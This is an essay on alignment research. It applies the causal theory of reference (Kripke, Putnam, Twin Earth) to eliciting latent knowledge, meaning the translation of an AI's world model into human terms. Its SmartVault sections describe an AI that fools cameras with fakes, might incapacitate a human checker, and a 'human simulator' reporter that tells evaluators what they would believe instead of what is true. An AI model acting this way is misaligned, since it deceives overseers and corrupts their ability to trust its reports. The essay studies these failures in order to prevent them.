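# Causal theories of reference as a standard for translating what AI systems believe into human terms

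## The translation problem and the causal theory of reference

According to the causal theory of reference, a view in the philosophy of language, a word names the thing at the origin of its use. Someone once attached the word to a person, an object or a kind of stuff, other people picked it up, and it goes on naming that thing whatever later users believe about it. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the theory around 1970, against the older idea that a word names whatever fits the descriptions its users have in mind.

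AI safety researchers face a similar question. An AI system that learns to predict the world builds an internal representation of how it works, called a *world model*, which may not use human categories. To ask the system whether a diamond is still in a room, people have to determine which part of its world model corresponds to "the diamond is in the room". One proposal is to use the causal theory and pick the part that tracks the thing that gave rise to the word's use.

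### Two models and a reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the translation task in the form most people now discuss. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Some plans would end with the diamond gone but the camera still showing it in place. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes the start of a camera recording and a plan of action and predicts how the recording will continue. If it predicts the recording correctly even when someone has tampered with the camera, it must have represented the tampering somewhere. So they add a second part, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in human language.

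To have something definite to reason about, they assume that predictor and human both think in Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, and every variable comes with a rule giving its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. A weather example from Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, will do as an illustration if we cut it down to three nodes: whether the sun shone today, what the thermometer reads and what the rain gauge reads, with an arrow from sunshine to each instrument. Suppose sun and no sun are equally likely beforehand, a warm reading has probability 0.8 with sun and 0.3 without, and a dry gauge has probability 0.9 with sun and 0.5 without. The instruments read warm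 and dry. Then

P(sun | warm, dry) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.36 / 0.435 ≈ 0.83

Nobody looked at the sky, so sunshine is a *latent variable* here, a quantity that the model infers without observing. The question "is the diamond in the room?" is also about a latent variable, since people see only the recording.

The predictor's net and the human's net share the recording and the plan of action, but everything in between may differ. The predictor infers values for its own variables, *w*. For each node *h* in the human net, some function *f* computes the value of *h* from *w*. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to apply *f* to fill in the human nodes, then answer the question from them as a human would. A reporter that works this way is the *direct translator*.

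A rival reporter, the *human simulator*, ignores most of *w*. It uses only the plan and the recording, including the part the predictor has forecast, to work out what a human would infer. The authors describe the direct translator as filling in the human nodes with what the human should believe, and the human simulator as filling them in with what the human would believe. The two agree wherever people can tell from the recording what happened. If a thief has fooled the camera well enough, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

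### Where the translating functions come from

The more the two sets of categories differ, the harder it is to write down *f*. Christiano and colleagues begin with an easy case. The human net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" (their name for the vault), "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has one node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. Here *f* is a short loop that runs through the positions, finds the diamond, and looks up which of the human options covers those coordinates.

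But the loop only works because "diamond" is already one of the values the predictor's nodes can take. If each node held a configuration of atoms instead, someone would have to decide which configurations count as the diamond before the loop could start, so the difficulty would lie in defining "diamond" rather than in the geometry.

An *ontology mismatch* occurs when an AI's world model uses different categories from the human one. The standard example is a human who models the world as rigid bodies and an AI that models it as atoms and the void. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but don't expect it to come true. They also imagine an AI that forecasts society from principles about memes, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about a model too messy to describe as either more or less abstract than ours. They call finding the right correspondence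 between the two models *ontology identification*. *ARC's first technical report*, in which their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, announced the work, presents this mapping as the core difficulty.

They do not know how to define the correspondence. In a footnote they write that they have "no precise way to specify what these functions should do", nor an account of why such functions should exist. What they have is an intuition. Both nets make good predictions about reality, so each must correspond to reality in some way that explains its success. Direct translation should then compose the two correspondences, first from the predictor's net to reality and then from reality to the human's net:

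*f* = (reality → human model) ∘ (AI model → reality)

They add that a better philosophical understanding of this might be one way to attack the problem, though perhaps not a necessary one, and they don't pursue it. That was reasonable because they were looking for cases in which a proposed training scheme plainly fails, and needed only examples where everyone can see the right answer. But their informal tests for whether an AI "knows" something rely on the same unexplained relation. The question must concern something in the world, which they call the "real world referent Z". The AI's computation must contain a feature that is robustly correlated with Z, and that correlation must be part of why the AI performs well. They do not explain what makes the question about Z rather than some close neighbour of Z.

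The gap was still open four and a half years later, when Friedl and colleagues proved an impossibility result about training. Suppose that developers reward answers according to an evaluator's best guess, that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method does not favor any one of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others. Then the method may produce an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept, which is the human simulator under a more general name. The theorem assumes that the AI and its developers share one set of variables, each with its own name, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Under this assumption, an answer is honest if it gives the value of the named variable that is most probable under the AI's own model, given what the AI observes. Friedl and colleagues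 acknowledge that the assumption hides a difficulty, and ask what an honest answer would be when the variable in question maps to nothing in the AI's model.

So a theory of reference, however good, could at most settle what the correct translation is. It would not solve the training problem, but someone with a perfect training method would still need that answer to know what to train for.

### Descriptivism

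The half of the composition that runs from reality to the human model depends on what human words name. The natural first answer is *descriptivism*: a word names whatever fits what its users believe about it. As a recipe for translation this is attractive. Collect what people believe about diamonds, then search the world model for something that behaves that way. Christiano and colleagues sketch a strategy of this sort in an appendix. If the predictor thinks in quarks, one could specify diamond as some unknown configuration of quarks that is rare, occurs in the Earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly, and then look for a function of the predictor's variables that fits. A few facts single diamonds out, they suggest, and the remaining facts serve as a check. (They propose this as a way to make the direct translator simpler to learn. It is not meant as a theory of meaning.)

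In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, Kripke attacked the most flexible version of descriptivism, on which a speaker associates a name with a cluster of properties. If a single object has most of these properties, with the important ones perhaps counting for more, the name refers to that object. If no single object does, the name refers to nothing. On this view, a speaker can also know without investigating that the bearer of the name, if it exists, has most of the properties.

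People often know too little about someone for their descriptions to determine whom a name refers to. A person in the street may know only that Richard Feynman is a physicist or something, which fits thousands of people. Kripke thinks that the speaker is still talking about Feynman.

People are also wrong about the things they name too often for descriptivism to be right, as Kripke's best-known example is meant to show. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt actually did the work and died, and his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Schmidt is then the only person who fits the description, so descriptivism implies that everyone who has used the name "Gödel" on the strength of that description has been talking about Schmidt. Kripke replies that they have been talking about Gödel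 and believing something false about him.

The argument depends on a judgement about an invented story, and readers who don't share that judgement can reject the argument, but Kripke supported it with real cases. Richard Dedekind was the first to state the axioms of arithmetic named after Giuseppe Peano. People who credit Peano with them are saying something false about Peano, rather than something true about Dedekind. Kripke also reports that biblical scholars believe Jonah was a real prophet but reject practically everything the Bible says about him, so a name can refer to someone even if the descriptions associated with it fit nobody.

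Weakening the description, so that "Gödel" means the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof, does not solve the problem. People can attribute the proof to Gödel only if they are already referring to him, so the name's reference would never be fixed if everyone relied on this description.

Suppose an AI in the Schmidt story has read the archives and worked out that Gödel took credit for Schmidt's theorem. Its world model has separate variables for the two men. Someone asks whether Gödel took credit for another man's work. A reporter that translates by description looks for whoever proved the theorem, consults the variable for Schmidt, and answers no. The world model is sound, and the error comes from translating through a false human belief, not from dishonesty or bad prediction. Such errors should become more common as AI systems learn more that people don't know.

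Kripke had a further objection, which matters for any system that compares possible plans. Aristotle might never have gone into philosophy, and when we talk about what would have happened in that case, we are still talking about Aristotle. Kripke calls names *rigid* because they refer to the same thing even when we describe situations in which it lacks the properties we know it by. The predictor in the vault models situations that haven't happened. In one of its predicted futures, the object that best fits people's description of the diamond may be a piece of glass on the pedestal, but the question "is the diamond still there?" should still be about the diamond.

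### A naming and a chain

Kripke illustrates his alternative with a baby whose parents give it a name. They talk about the child to friends, other people meet it, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker, forming a chain. Someone at the far end of such a chain, who has forgotten where he heard of Feynman and couldn't tell him from any other physicist, still refers to Feynman when he uses the name, because the chain leads back to the man. Kripke calls the first step an initial baptism, in which the person giving the name may point at the thing or describe it.

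On the causal theory, what a speaker refers to with a name depends on how he actually acquired it, even if he misremembers this. Suppose a speaker picked up "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator, but later comes to believe that he got it from Jones, who uses the name for a German spy. He is still talking about the orator. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), an entry by the philosopher Michael Devitt, describes speakers as borrowing their reference from people earlier in the chain, whom they need not remember. Devitt considers this a radical break with tradition, because the speaker may have no access to the facts that determine what he is referring to. The general thesis that what a word or thought is about depends partly on matters outside the speaker's head is called *semantic externalism*. It creates a problem for anyone building a reporter, because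 asking people what they mean by a word will reveal their beliefs about its referent, and on this view those beliefs do not determine what the referent is.

Descriptions keep a small role in the causal theory, since they can fix what a name refers to. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. Friedl and colleagues use it as an example of a latent variable that became an observed one. Kripke remarks that if Urbain Le Verrier named the planet before anyone had seen it, he fixed the name by describing it as the planet that causes such-and-such disturbances in the orbits of other planets. That description is not what the name means, because if something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, it would have caused no such disturbances but would still have been Neptune.

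Kripke refused to call any of this a theory. He thought he had a better picture than the descriptivists but said that exact conditions for reference would be very complicated, and his examples suggest why. A causal chain alone isn't enough. Someone who hears of Napoleon and names a pet aardvark after him has a causal link to the emperor but isn't using the name to refer to him, so Kripke requires that each person who receives a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Some chain may connect children's use of "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, but the children are probably not referring to him. Kripke was unsure about a teacher who tells a class that "George Smith" squared the circle, using his next-door neighbour's name because it was the first to come to mind. He was inclined to think that the pupils do not then have a false belief about the neighbour.

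These gaps do little to weaken the argument against descriptivism, but they matter more when the picture is used as a standard for translation, which has to determine what words refer to even when nobody has yet examined them. The picture also assumes the intention to keep a reference without explaining it, which is harmless among human speakers but much less so when one of the links is a machine.

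A single baptism is a weak basis for a word that people use for centuries, and it can't account for names whose reference has changed, because the baptism is a past event that can't change. Devitt therefore stresses that people keep attaching a name to its bearer in later face-to-face encounters, which gives the name many groundings. The things present when a word is introduced or in these later direct uses are its *founding samples*.

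### From names to kinds

Putnam and, independently, Kripke extended the causal theory from names of individuals to words like "diamond", "water" and "gold". Someone introduces "gold" in the presence of some samples, and from then on the word covers everything with the same internal structure as those samples, which turned out to be everything made of the element with atomic number 79. The people who introduced the word knew nothing of atomic numbers and didn't need to, because the samples and their structure determined what it referred to. If a few lumps of iron pyrites, which only looks like gold, had got in among the first samples, the word still wouldn't cover them, because their structure differs from that of the other samples. A class whose members share an underlying nature that explains their visible features is a *natural kind*. Putnam's slogan was that meanings "just ain't in the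 head", and he argued for it with Twin Earth, an imagined planet whose lakes hold a perfect lookalike of water.

### The causal standard

Putting the philosophical half together with the AI half gives the proposal a form that one can test. To translate a human word into the terms of an AI's world model:

1. Find what stands at the origin of the word's use, by following the chain of speakers back to the founding samples.
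2. Find what the samples have in common. For the name of an individual this is trivial, since the sample is the individual. For a kind word it is the underlying nature that the samples share.
3. Find the variable in the AI's world model, or the function of several variables, that tracks this thing or this nature. Call it the *matching variable*.

All three are straightforward for "gold". The origin is a collection of lumps and nuggets, and the lumps share an atomic number. A predictor that models the world as particles, with no node for gold, still represents how many protons each nucleus contains, and the matching variable is a function of those counts. A search by description for a heavy yellow metal might well have found the same function. But Kripke thought people could conceivably be mistaken about the colour, for example because of an optical illusion. In that case, the search by description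 would have gone wrong and the causal standard would not.

The first two steps replace the arrow from reality to the human model, and Kripke and Putnam supply most of their content. The third replaces the arrow from the AI's model to reality. Kripke and Putnam offer little help with this step because they were writing about speakers, not the insides of a predictor. "Tracks" can't just mean "correlates with", because the diamond's presence ordinarily correlates almost perfectly with people's belief that it is present, and a capable predictor will represent both.

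The guarded diamond case raises a problem for step 3. People usually use labels to tell an AI which variable they want, but a human-belief variable, which tracks what people think is the case, can match every label they give. Step 3 is also difficult in practice for trained neural networks. Even when the target is agreed, someone has to show that a variable for it exists among millions of numbers and that changing it has the effects it should.

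"Water" and "diamond" are difficult cases for step 2 because any set of samples shares many properties, and the standard has to pick out one. "Chair", "money" and "good" are harder still because their samples may share no underlying nature.

Most of the remaining problems arise in step 1, which requires more than plain history. People have called convincing fakes "diamonds", so fakes are also among the causes of the word's use. A strawberry that someone builds from scratch looks right but has the wrong past, and deciding whether it counts as a strawberry requires a way to tell normal causal routes from abnormal ones. The use of "miasma", the bad air that doctors once blamed for disease, does have causes, but perhaps none that its users would have accepted as what they meant. The search for what caused the use of "ghost" may find only states of human minds. A name can also drift away from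 its first bearer, as "Madagascar" did, which leaves open which of its uses count as the origin. And when a chatbot produces the name "Peano", it is not obvious that the causal chain reaches the chatbot, because Kripke requires each new user to intend to keep the reference.

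## Water and diamond: how samples fix what a natural-kind word names

Step 2 of the causal standard is to find what a word's founding samples have in common. For "water" this seems easy now because the formula is well known. The standard also depends on a less obvious claim, that "water" already named H2O before anyone had heard of hydrogen. An AI will often know more about the samples than the people who question it, so those people are in roughly the same position as an English speaker in 1750, who used the word "water" without knowing what water is made of.

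### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, argued the point with a story about Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours where some of the inhabitants speak English. Its lakes and seas hold a liquid with a long, complicated formula that he shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell XYZ from water. It tastes the same, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and people there call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word means the same on both planets. After some chemistry, they would report home that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

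Putnam then moves the date back to 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemical composition of what they called "water". Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth share every belief about it, and we can suppose they also have the same feelings and inner monologue. Putnam holds that Oscar₁'s word still applied to H2O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, just as those words would in 1950. Since the two men are psychologically identical, something outside them must explain why their words apply to different things.

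On Putnam's account, the local liquid fixes what "water" names. Someone who points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water" stipulates that a thing is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Putnam writes this relation as *same*_L, and *x* bears it to *y* when both are liquids and they agree in important physical properties. Finding out whether the relation holds may take any amount of scientific work, and later work may overturn the answer, but whether it holds doesn't depend on anyone having done the work. If a bottle of XYZ had reached London in 1750, Oscar₁ would have called it water and been wrong. Chemists who refused to call it water fifty years later would have been correcting his mistake without changing the word's meaning.

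Defining "water" by pointing at a glass presupposes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what people have called "water" on other occasions. If it turns out to hold gin, the speaker doesn't want the definition to stand. One glass of gin, like the pyrites among the gold, therefore doesn't change what the word names. Convincing fakes raise a different problem, because they can make many of the samples wrong.

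Putnam's best argument that people in the past meant their words this way concerns Archimedes and a piece of metal, X, that no test of his day could have told from gold. Suppose an experiment shows Archimedes that X, unlike everything else he calls gold, separates into two metals when it melts. He could see the irregularity without any modern theory, and Putnam thinks he would conclude that X may not be gold. If so, his use of the word already depended on whatever the normal pieces have in common. Putnam admits that one could imagine an Archimedes who counts X as gold just because it looks like gold. He can't rule out this use in ancient Greek, though he has no serious doubt that present-day English works differently.

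Most kind words today have experts, though nobody in 1750 was an expert on the composition of water. Putnam says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are identical. His word "elm" still names elms, because he belongs to a community in which some people can tell. Likewise, people who wear gold rings needn't know how to test for gold, so long as they can find someone who does. He calls this the *division of linguistic labour* and conjectures that every linguistic community has it. A reporter with a complete map of the asker's mind may therefore still be unable to work out what the asker's words refer to. If Putnam asks whether the tree in his garden is an elm, his concept is something like "common deciduous tree", which fits a beech equally well. The standard has to rely on botanists to pick out the trees that his word names.

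Kripke's point that names are rigid carries over to kind words. Putnam distinguishes two readings of "this is water". For every possible world *W* and every *x* in *W*:

(1) *x* is water ⇔ *x* bears *same*_L to the stuff that "this" picks out in *W*

(2) *x* is water ⇔ *x* bears *same*_L to the stuff that "this" picks out in the actual world

He thinks speakers intend (2). Under (1), an AI instructed to keep a tank full of water could fill it with XYZ, arrange for people to point at XYZ when they explain the word, and count this as success. Under (2), nothing the AI does after receiving the instructions changes what counts as water.

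### Diamonds when the physics changes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *diamond maximizer* is the problem of writing a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal serves as a test case because it seems free of the vagueness of human values, so any remaining difficulty must come from somewhere else. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that bond covalently to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons.

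Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI whose programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the AI's world model, every atom is a token with a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The programmers want diamond, so the AI's goal is to maximise the number of type-6 tokens whose list contains exactly four other 6s. It considers only universes built from such tokens. Then experiments reveal nuclear and quantum physics, which none of those universes contains directly. The simplest one that still predicts the data contains a gigantic computer, made of old-fashioned atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the AI's camera. The AI therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that imagined computer, and its goal no longer applies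 to the stones in front of it.

The commonsense conclusion for the AI is that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls getting the AI to reach this conclusion *utility rebinding* and says no candidate formula is known. It adds that the problem would probably arise well before the AI discovered any new physics, since the AI may first find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

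The causal standard can help here. A definition written in type-6 tokens stops working when the world model no longer contains those tokens, but the stones in the jeweller's window are still there, and one can use the new model to look for what they share, as chemists did with water. Arbital lists an idea of this sort, which is to identify diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. This requires a world model in which one can look up causes, such as a Bayes net, so not every program that predicts well will do. (Pictures of diamonds also have causes other than diamonds, which is the difficulty with the guarded diamond.) Arbital also calls for the boundaries of the target category to be a matter of historical fact that the agent's later decisions cannot change, and reading (2) meets this requirement.

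A commenter on the Arbital page thinks the problem is partly an artefact of the example. On this view, whatever method first taught the system what a word refers to could run again under the new physics, so only designers who write "diamond" directly into the model's vocabulary have this problem. If that is right, the causal standard is one way of saying what the method should aim at. But the method has to pick the right shared property every time it runs, and Yudkowsky's supposedly crisp definition of diamond shows how easy it is to pick the wrong one. Every molecule of cholesterol contains two carbon atoms that bond to exactly four other carbons, so under his definition every human body contains some diamond. That makes the definition wrong as a translation of the English word, although the maximiser would still make solid lattices, because they hold far more such atoms per gram.

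### What mined stones have in common

Suppose that samples, rather than the definition, fix what "diamond" names, and that the people who gave the word its use had seen only clear mined stones. Here are four variables that an AI's world model might contain, with the stones that would be diamonds under each.

| Stone | Tetrahedral carbon lattice | Any carbon | Tetrahedral carbon lattice formed underground | Clear hard stone |
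|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined diamond | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Laboratory-grown diamond | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hexagonal diamond (from a meteorite) | yes | yes | no | doubtful |
| Cubic zirconia | no | no | no | yes |
| Graphite | no | yes | no | no |

In a tetrahedral lattice, each atom bonds to four neighbours. Hexagonal diamond has the same bonds as ordinary diamond, but its layers are stacked differently and its natural specimens are tiny, impure grains, which is why its entry in the last column is "doubtful". Cubic zirconia is an oxide of zirconium that jewellers sell as imitation diamond.

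All four candidates fit every founding sample, because every sample was a mined diamond. A thousand more mined stones would not help to choose among them, because the candidates differ only in which things outside the samples they fit.

A statistician could reply that absent samples are evidence too. Suppose that one in ten of the carbon objects people handled was a diamond, and that the objects they pointed at were random draws from whatever the word names. If the word named any carbon, the chance of ten diamonds in a row would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If it named the tetrahedral lattice, the chance would be practically 1. This rules out "any carbon", and the same reasoning rules out "clear hard stone" if there are enough other clear hard stones around. But the chance would also be practically 1 if the word named only lattices formed underground, because nearly every diamond people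 handled before laboratories grew them had come out of the ground. The method can distinguish two candidate meanings only if enough of the objects people have handled fit one but not the other.

The causal standard has another way to choose among candidate natures, because step 2 asks for the one that *explains* the samples' visible features. The rigid network of bonds explains why diamond is hard. Being made of carbon doesn't, since graphite is also carbon and is soft enough to write with. Being a clear hard stone doesn't either, because that is what needs explaining. Underground formation also seems irrelevant if we want to explain only hardness and sparkle, but it helps explain why diamonds were scarce and expensive, which matters to many people who buy them.

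Putnam's relation *same*_L requires agreement in *important* physical properties, and he says that importance is relative to interests. The important properties are normally structural, but he allows that someone using XYZ as water may sometimes refer to it as water. If we found animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry, whether they were tigers would depend on the context. Oscar₁'s reference depended on something outside his head, but being H2O was the relevant similarity partly because of what he and his neighbours cared about.

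In their textbook *Language and Reality*, Devitt and Kim Sterelny named the general difficulty the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". A tiger is also a cat, a mammal and an animal, so when someone points at one and introduces a word, something has to make the word attach to the sample *as* a tiger. The causal link can't do this by itself, because it runs to the whole animal.

They reply by giving descriptions some role again. The person who introduces the word must think of the sample, perhaps not consciously, under a description that marks the word as a natural-kind word, and under others that determine which of the sample's natures is relevant. People who learn the word later don't need these descriptions, because they borrow its reference. In this mixed theory, descriptions help fix the reference when the word is introduced, and causal chains pass it on from there. Putnam's own example,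 "this liquid is water", already included such a description in the word "liquid", which he called a marker.

​Human speakers bring the needed thoughts along without effort, and for them it is a fair reply.

A reporter has a harder time, because nobody wrote down what the first users of "diamond" had in mind, and different users may have had different things in mind. It also has to rely on a human belief, which the causal standard was supposed to make unnecessary. That belief can be much less detailed than a full theory of diamonds, which is an advantage over descriptivism, but it then leaves a lot open. "This mineral is diamond" rules out reading "diamond" as "any carbon", since graphite is a different mineral. It does not obviously rule out a reading on which diamonds must form underground, because mineralogists usually reserve "mineral" for things that formed naturally.

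Some questions about what a word covers could not have occurred to its first users. One, raised on Arbital, is whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the usual carbon-12, would count as carbon for a diamond maximiser. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by stipulation. Mined diamonds are so old that practically all their carbon-14 has decayed, so the samples don't settle the question, and the people who introduced the word had no view about neutrons.

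### Jade, and a change in the jewellery rules

Sometimes the samples have more than one nature. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. The two have similar textures but quite different structures. Putnam concluded that there are two kinds of jade, and that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. He thought that if the samples had dozens of hidden structures, their superficial features would determine what the word applies to. The causal standard can treat mixed samples the same way, by matching "jade" to the variable "jadeite or nephrite".

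Joseph LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), objected that the history went differently. Chinese craftsmen had worked nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite arrived from Burma in quantity in the eighteenth century. On LaPorte's account, people could see that the new stone was different, and they came to accept it as jade anyway. That makes jade a real Twin Earth case, because the word's samples were all of one substance until a lookalike arrived from somewhere else. He thinks earlier use had left open whether "jade" applied to jadeite, and that speakers settled the question by a decision they could have made the other way. He therefore doesn't infer that they made a mistake, or that the word had covered jadeite from the start.

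Other philosophers have attacked the step from samples to hidden structure. *Water is not H2O* questions whether the ordinary kind water corresponds to a chemical kind at all. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that externalism cannot support Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth without the assumption that kinds have essences.

The word "diamond" has recently gone through something like LaPorte's process. In its guides on how sellers may describe jewellery, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defined a diamond as "a natural mineral consisting essentially of pure carbon crystallized in the isometric system" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). In 2018 the FTC removed the word "natural". It explained, in a passage quoted by the trade magazine National Jeweler, that mined stones were the only diamonds on the market when it first used the definition in 1956. Laboratories had since learned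 to make stones with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties, and the commission concluded, "Thus, they are diamonds."

So in 1956 the word "natural" excluded nothing that anyone could buy, and whether it belonged in the definition became a practical question only when the stones in the second row of the table came into existence. The FTC's reasoning sounds like Putnam's, since it moves from sameness of physical properties to sameness of kind. But the diamond-trade publisher Rapaport pointed out that in 2015 the International Organization for Standardization had required a diamond to be "created by nature". The publisher's chairman, Martin Rapaport, complained that the FTC had gone by physical properties and ignored scarcity and value. The two bodies don't disagree about the chemistry, and no further measurement would resolve their disagreement, so the case looks much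 more like LaPorte's picture than Putnam's.

The FTC's definition also differs from Yudkowsky's. It requires carbon crystallized in the isometric (cubic) system, so it excludes hexagonal diamond, even though every carbon atom inside it bonds to four others.

The change also did not let sellers call a laboratory-grown stone just "a diamond". Under the current text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, sellers should still disclose that such a stone is not mined. FTC staff have written to companies about this, in one case over an Instagram advertisement for a bracelet that mentioned diamonds but not the laboratory. The guides also say that sellers should not use the word "diamond" alone for a stone with fewer than seventeen polished facets, even though an uncut diamond is a diamond. These rules concern what buyers will infer from a word, which can differ from what the word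 refers to. The same distinction matters for a reporter, because "yes, it's a diamond" can correctly translate what the AI knows and still mislead someone who is about to pay the price of a mined stone.

If LaPorte is right, some questions also have no correct answer yet for a reporter to give. A system that had to classify a laboratory-grown stone in 1950 would have been deciding for its users whether such stones count as diamonds. Arbital advises asking the programmers about ambiguous matches instead of optimising for a mixture of the candidates. That seems sensible here, provided the system can tell an undecided question from one whose answer people don't know. Once people have decided, the causal standard can follow their decision, because the founding samples include the things present when speakers later use the word directly. When speakers start pointing at laboratory-grown stones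 and calling them diamonds, those stones join the samples, so forming underground can't be a requirement for being a diamond.

### What ordinary speakers say

Most philosophers of language have shared Putnam's judgement that XYZ is not water. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) recounts how arguments like his led many of them to give up description theories of kind words. Whether other people share the judgement is an empirical question, and the answer matters for the standard because a reporter has to answer questions as ordinary people mean them.

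Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, recruited 600 people online and gave each one a story about a liquid, a metal or an animal on Twin Earth. In every story it lacked the inner structure of water, gold or tigers, but in half the stories it looked and behaved just like the real thing. To avoid biasing these lookalike stories, the researchers took the wording from an earlier paper by someone who did not know their hypothesis. Participants then chose one of three statements. For the liquid, these were that it is water, that it is not water, or that there is a sense in which it is water but, if you think about what it really means to be water, also a sense in which it is not truly water at all.

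Among the 391 people who passed both comprehension checks, these were the choices for the lookalikes:

| Lookalike of | Both senses | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |

Only a quarter of participants gave Putnam's answer, that the liquid was not water, when it looked like water, compared with 81% when it didn't. Appearance therefore made a large difference, though it should make none if structure alone determines what counts as water. The researchers excluded about a third of their sample for failing the checks, but the effect of appearance remained when they included everyone.

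The long third option may simply have appealed to people who didn't want to commit themselves. In a second experiment, 182 people rated its two halves separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For the lookalikes, the average was 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it is not", both reliably but only slightly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues interpret this as evidence that kind words have two sets of criteria, one for structure and one for appearance. They concede that the agreement is moderate and that other interpretations are possible. People may be treating the liquid as a borderline case on a single scale, just as a man of five foot eleven is and isn't tall.

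Context also affected the answers. Another 456 people read one of the lookalike stories. In the water version, some then read a university's rule on supplying water for a science test, others read a town's rule against filling home pools with water without approval, and the rest read no rule. The gold and tiger versions were parallel. People who read the town's rule were more willing to count the lookalike as the real thing than people who read the university's, and those who read no rule fell in between. The effect was real but small, explaining about 4% of the variance. A story about genetically modified salmon produced the same pattern, both online and among 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But the salmon story states that the difference matters only for scientific classification, which may partly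 explain the result.

Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. Tobia and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Barbara Malt in which people judged tea to be 91% H2O and salt water only 83%, although they presumably count salt water as water and tea as something else. They also describe experiments by Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), who concluded that kind words are ambiguous. In their view, people sometimes use such a word for whatever its causal history leads back to and sometimes for whatever fits the description, and they switch easily between the two depending on context.

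If that is right, the causal standard finds the correct variable for only one of the two senses. A chemist who asks whether a tank contains water should get an answer about H2O. Someone who asks because a child might fall in needs an answer about any liquid that behaves like water, so a reporter that uses the H2O variable and answers "no" about a tank of XYZ has used the wrong variable. This is not difficult to fix in principle, because a system can detect when the two variables have different values and report both.

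In three experiments, Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (*Reports from Twin Earth*, 2021) found that speakers also gave weight to both appearance and underlying nature, but that their judgements varied by degree, according to how similar a new sample was to the familiar ones. This would be harder to accommodate than two separate senses of "water", which would give a reporter two yes-or-no variables to look for. If membership is a matter of degree, the variable that matches "water" is a measure of similarity, and someone still has to specify how much each kind of similarity counts.

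## The guarded diamond: why human labels point to human beliefs

Even if everyone agrees that "diamond" names a tetrahedral lattice of carbon, developers still have to get an AI to answer questions about that lattice rather than about something that nearly always accompanies it. This is step 3 of the causal standard. Developers usually attempt it with *labels*, which are the answers people record when they look at examples, and train the system until its answers match. But the labeller's belief causes the label, and the diamond influences the label only through that belief.

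### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues set their problem in a building full of sensors, and of actuators that let an AI act on the room. People can watch through a camera, but they don't know how to work all the actuators. So the AI considers many sequences of actions, the predictor forecasts what the camera would show after each, and a model trained on human judgements scores the forecasts. The AI then carries out the sequence with the best score.

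This search can produce deceptive footage without a thief's help. A sequence of actions that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal, or a picture of the room in front of the lens, scores as well as one that keeps the real diamond safe. More cameras would make such tricks harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might fool every camera. They treat a person who goes to check as one more sensor, since in the worst case the system could incapacitate that person and write the report itself.

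The obvious way to train a reporter is on scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault, so that people can tell what happened, including any clumsy tampering. The hope is that a reporter that matches people's labels on these scenes will also answer correctly about scenes no person could judge. The direct translator would, but the human simulator would not, even though it matches the same labels.

### From the diamond to the label

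In an ordinary scene, the label comes about like this:

diamond → light → camera → screen → human belief → label

The diamond reflects light into the camera, and the camera sends a picture to a screen. Someone looking at the screen comes to believe that the diamond is there and presses a key to label the picture "yes". Each step depends only on the one before, so the steps form a small Bayes net in which the belief *screens off* the diamond from the label. Once we know the belief, knowing about the diamond doesn't help us predict the label.

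P(label | belief, diamond) = P(label | belief)

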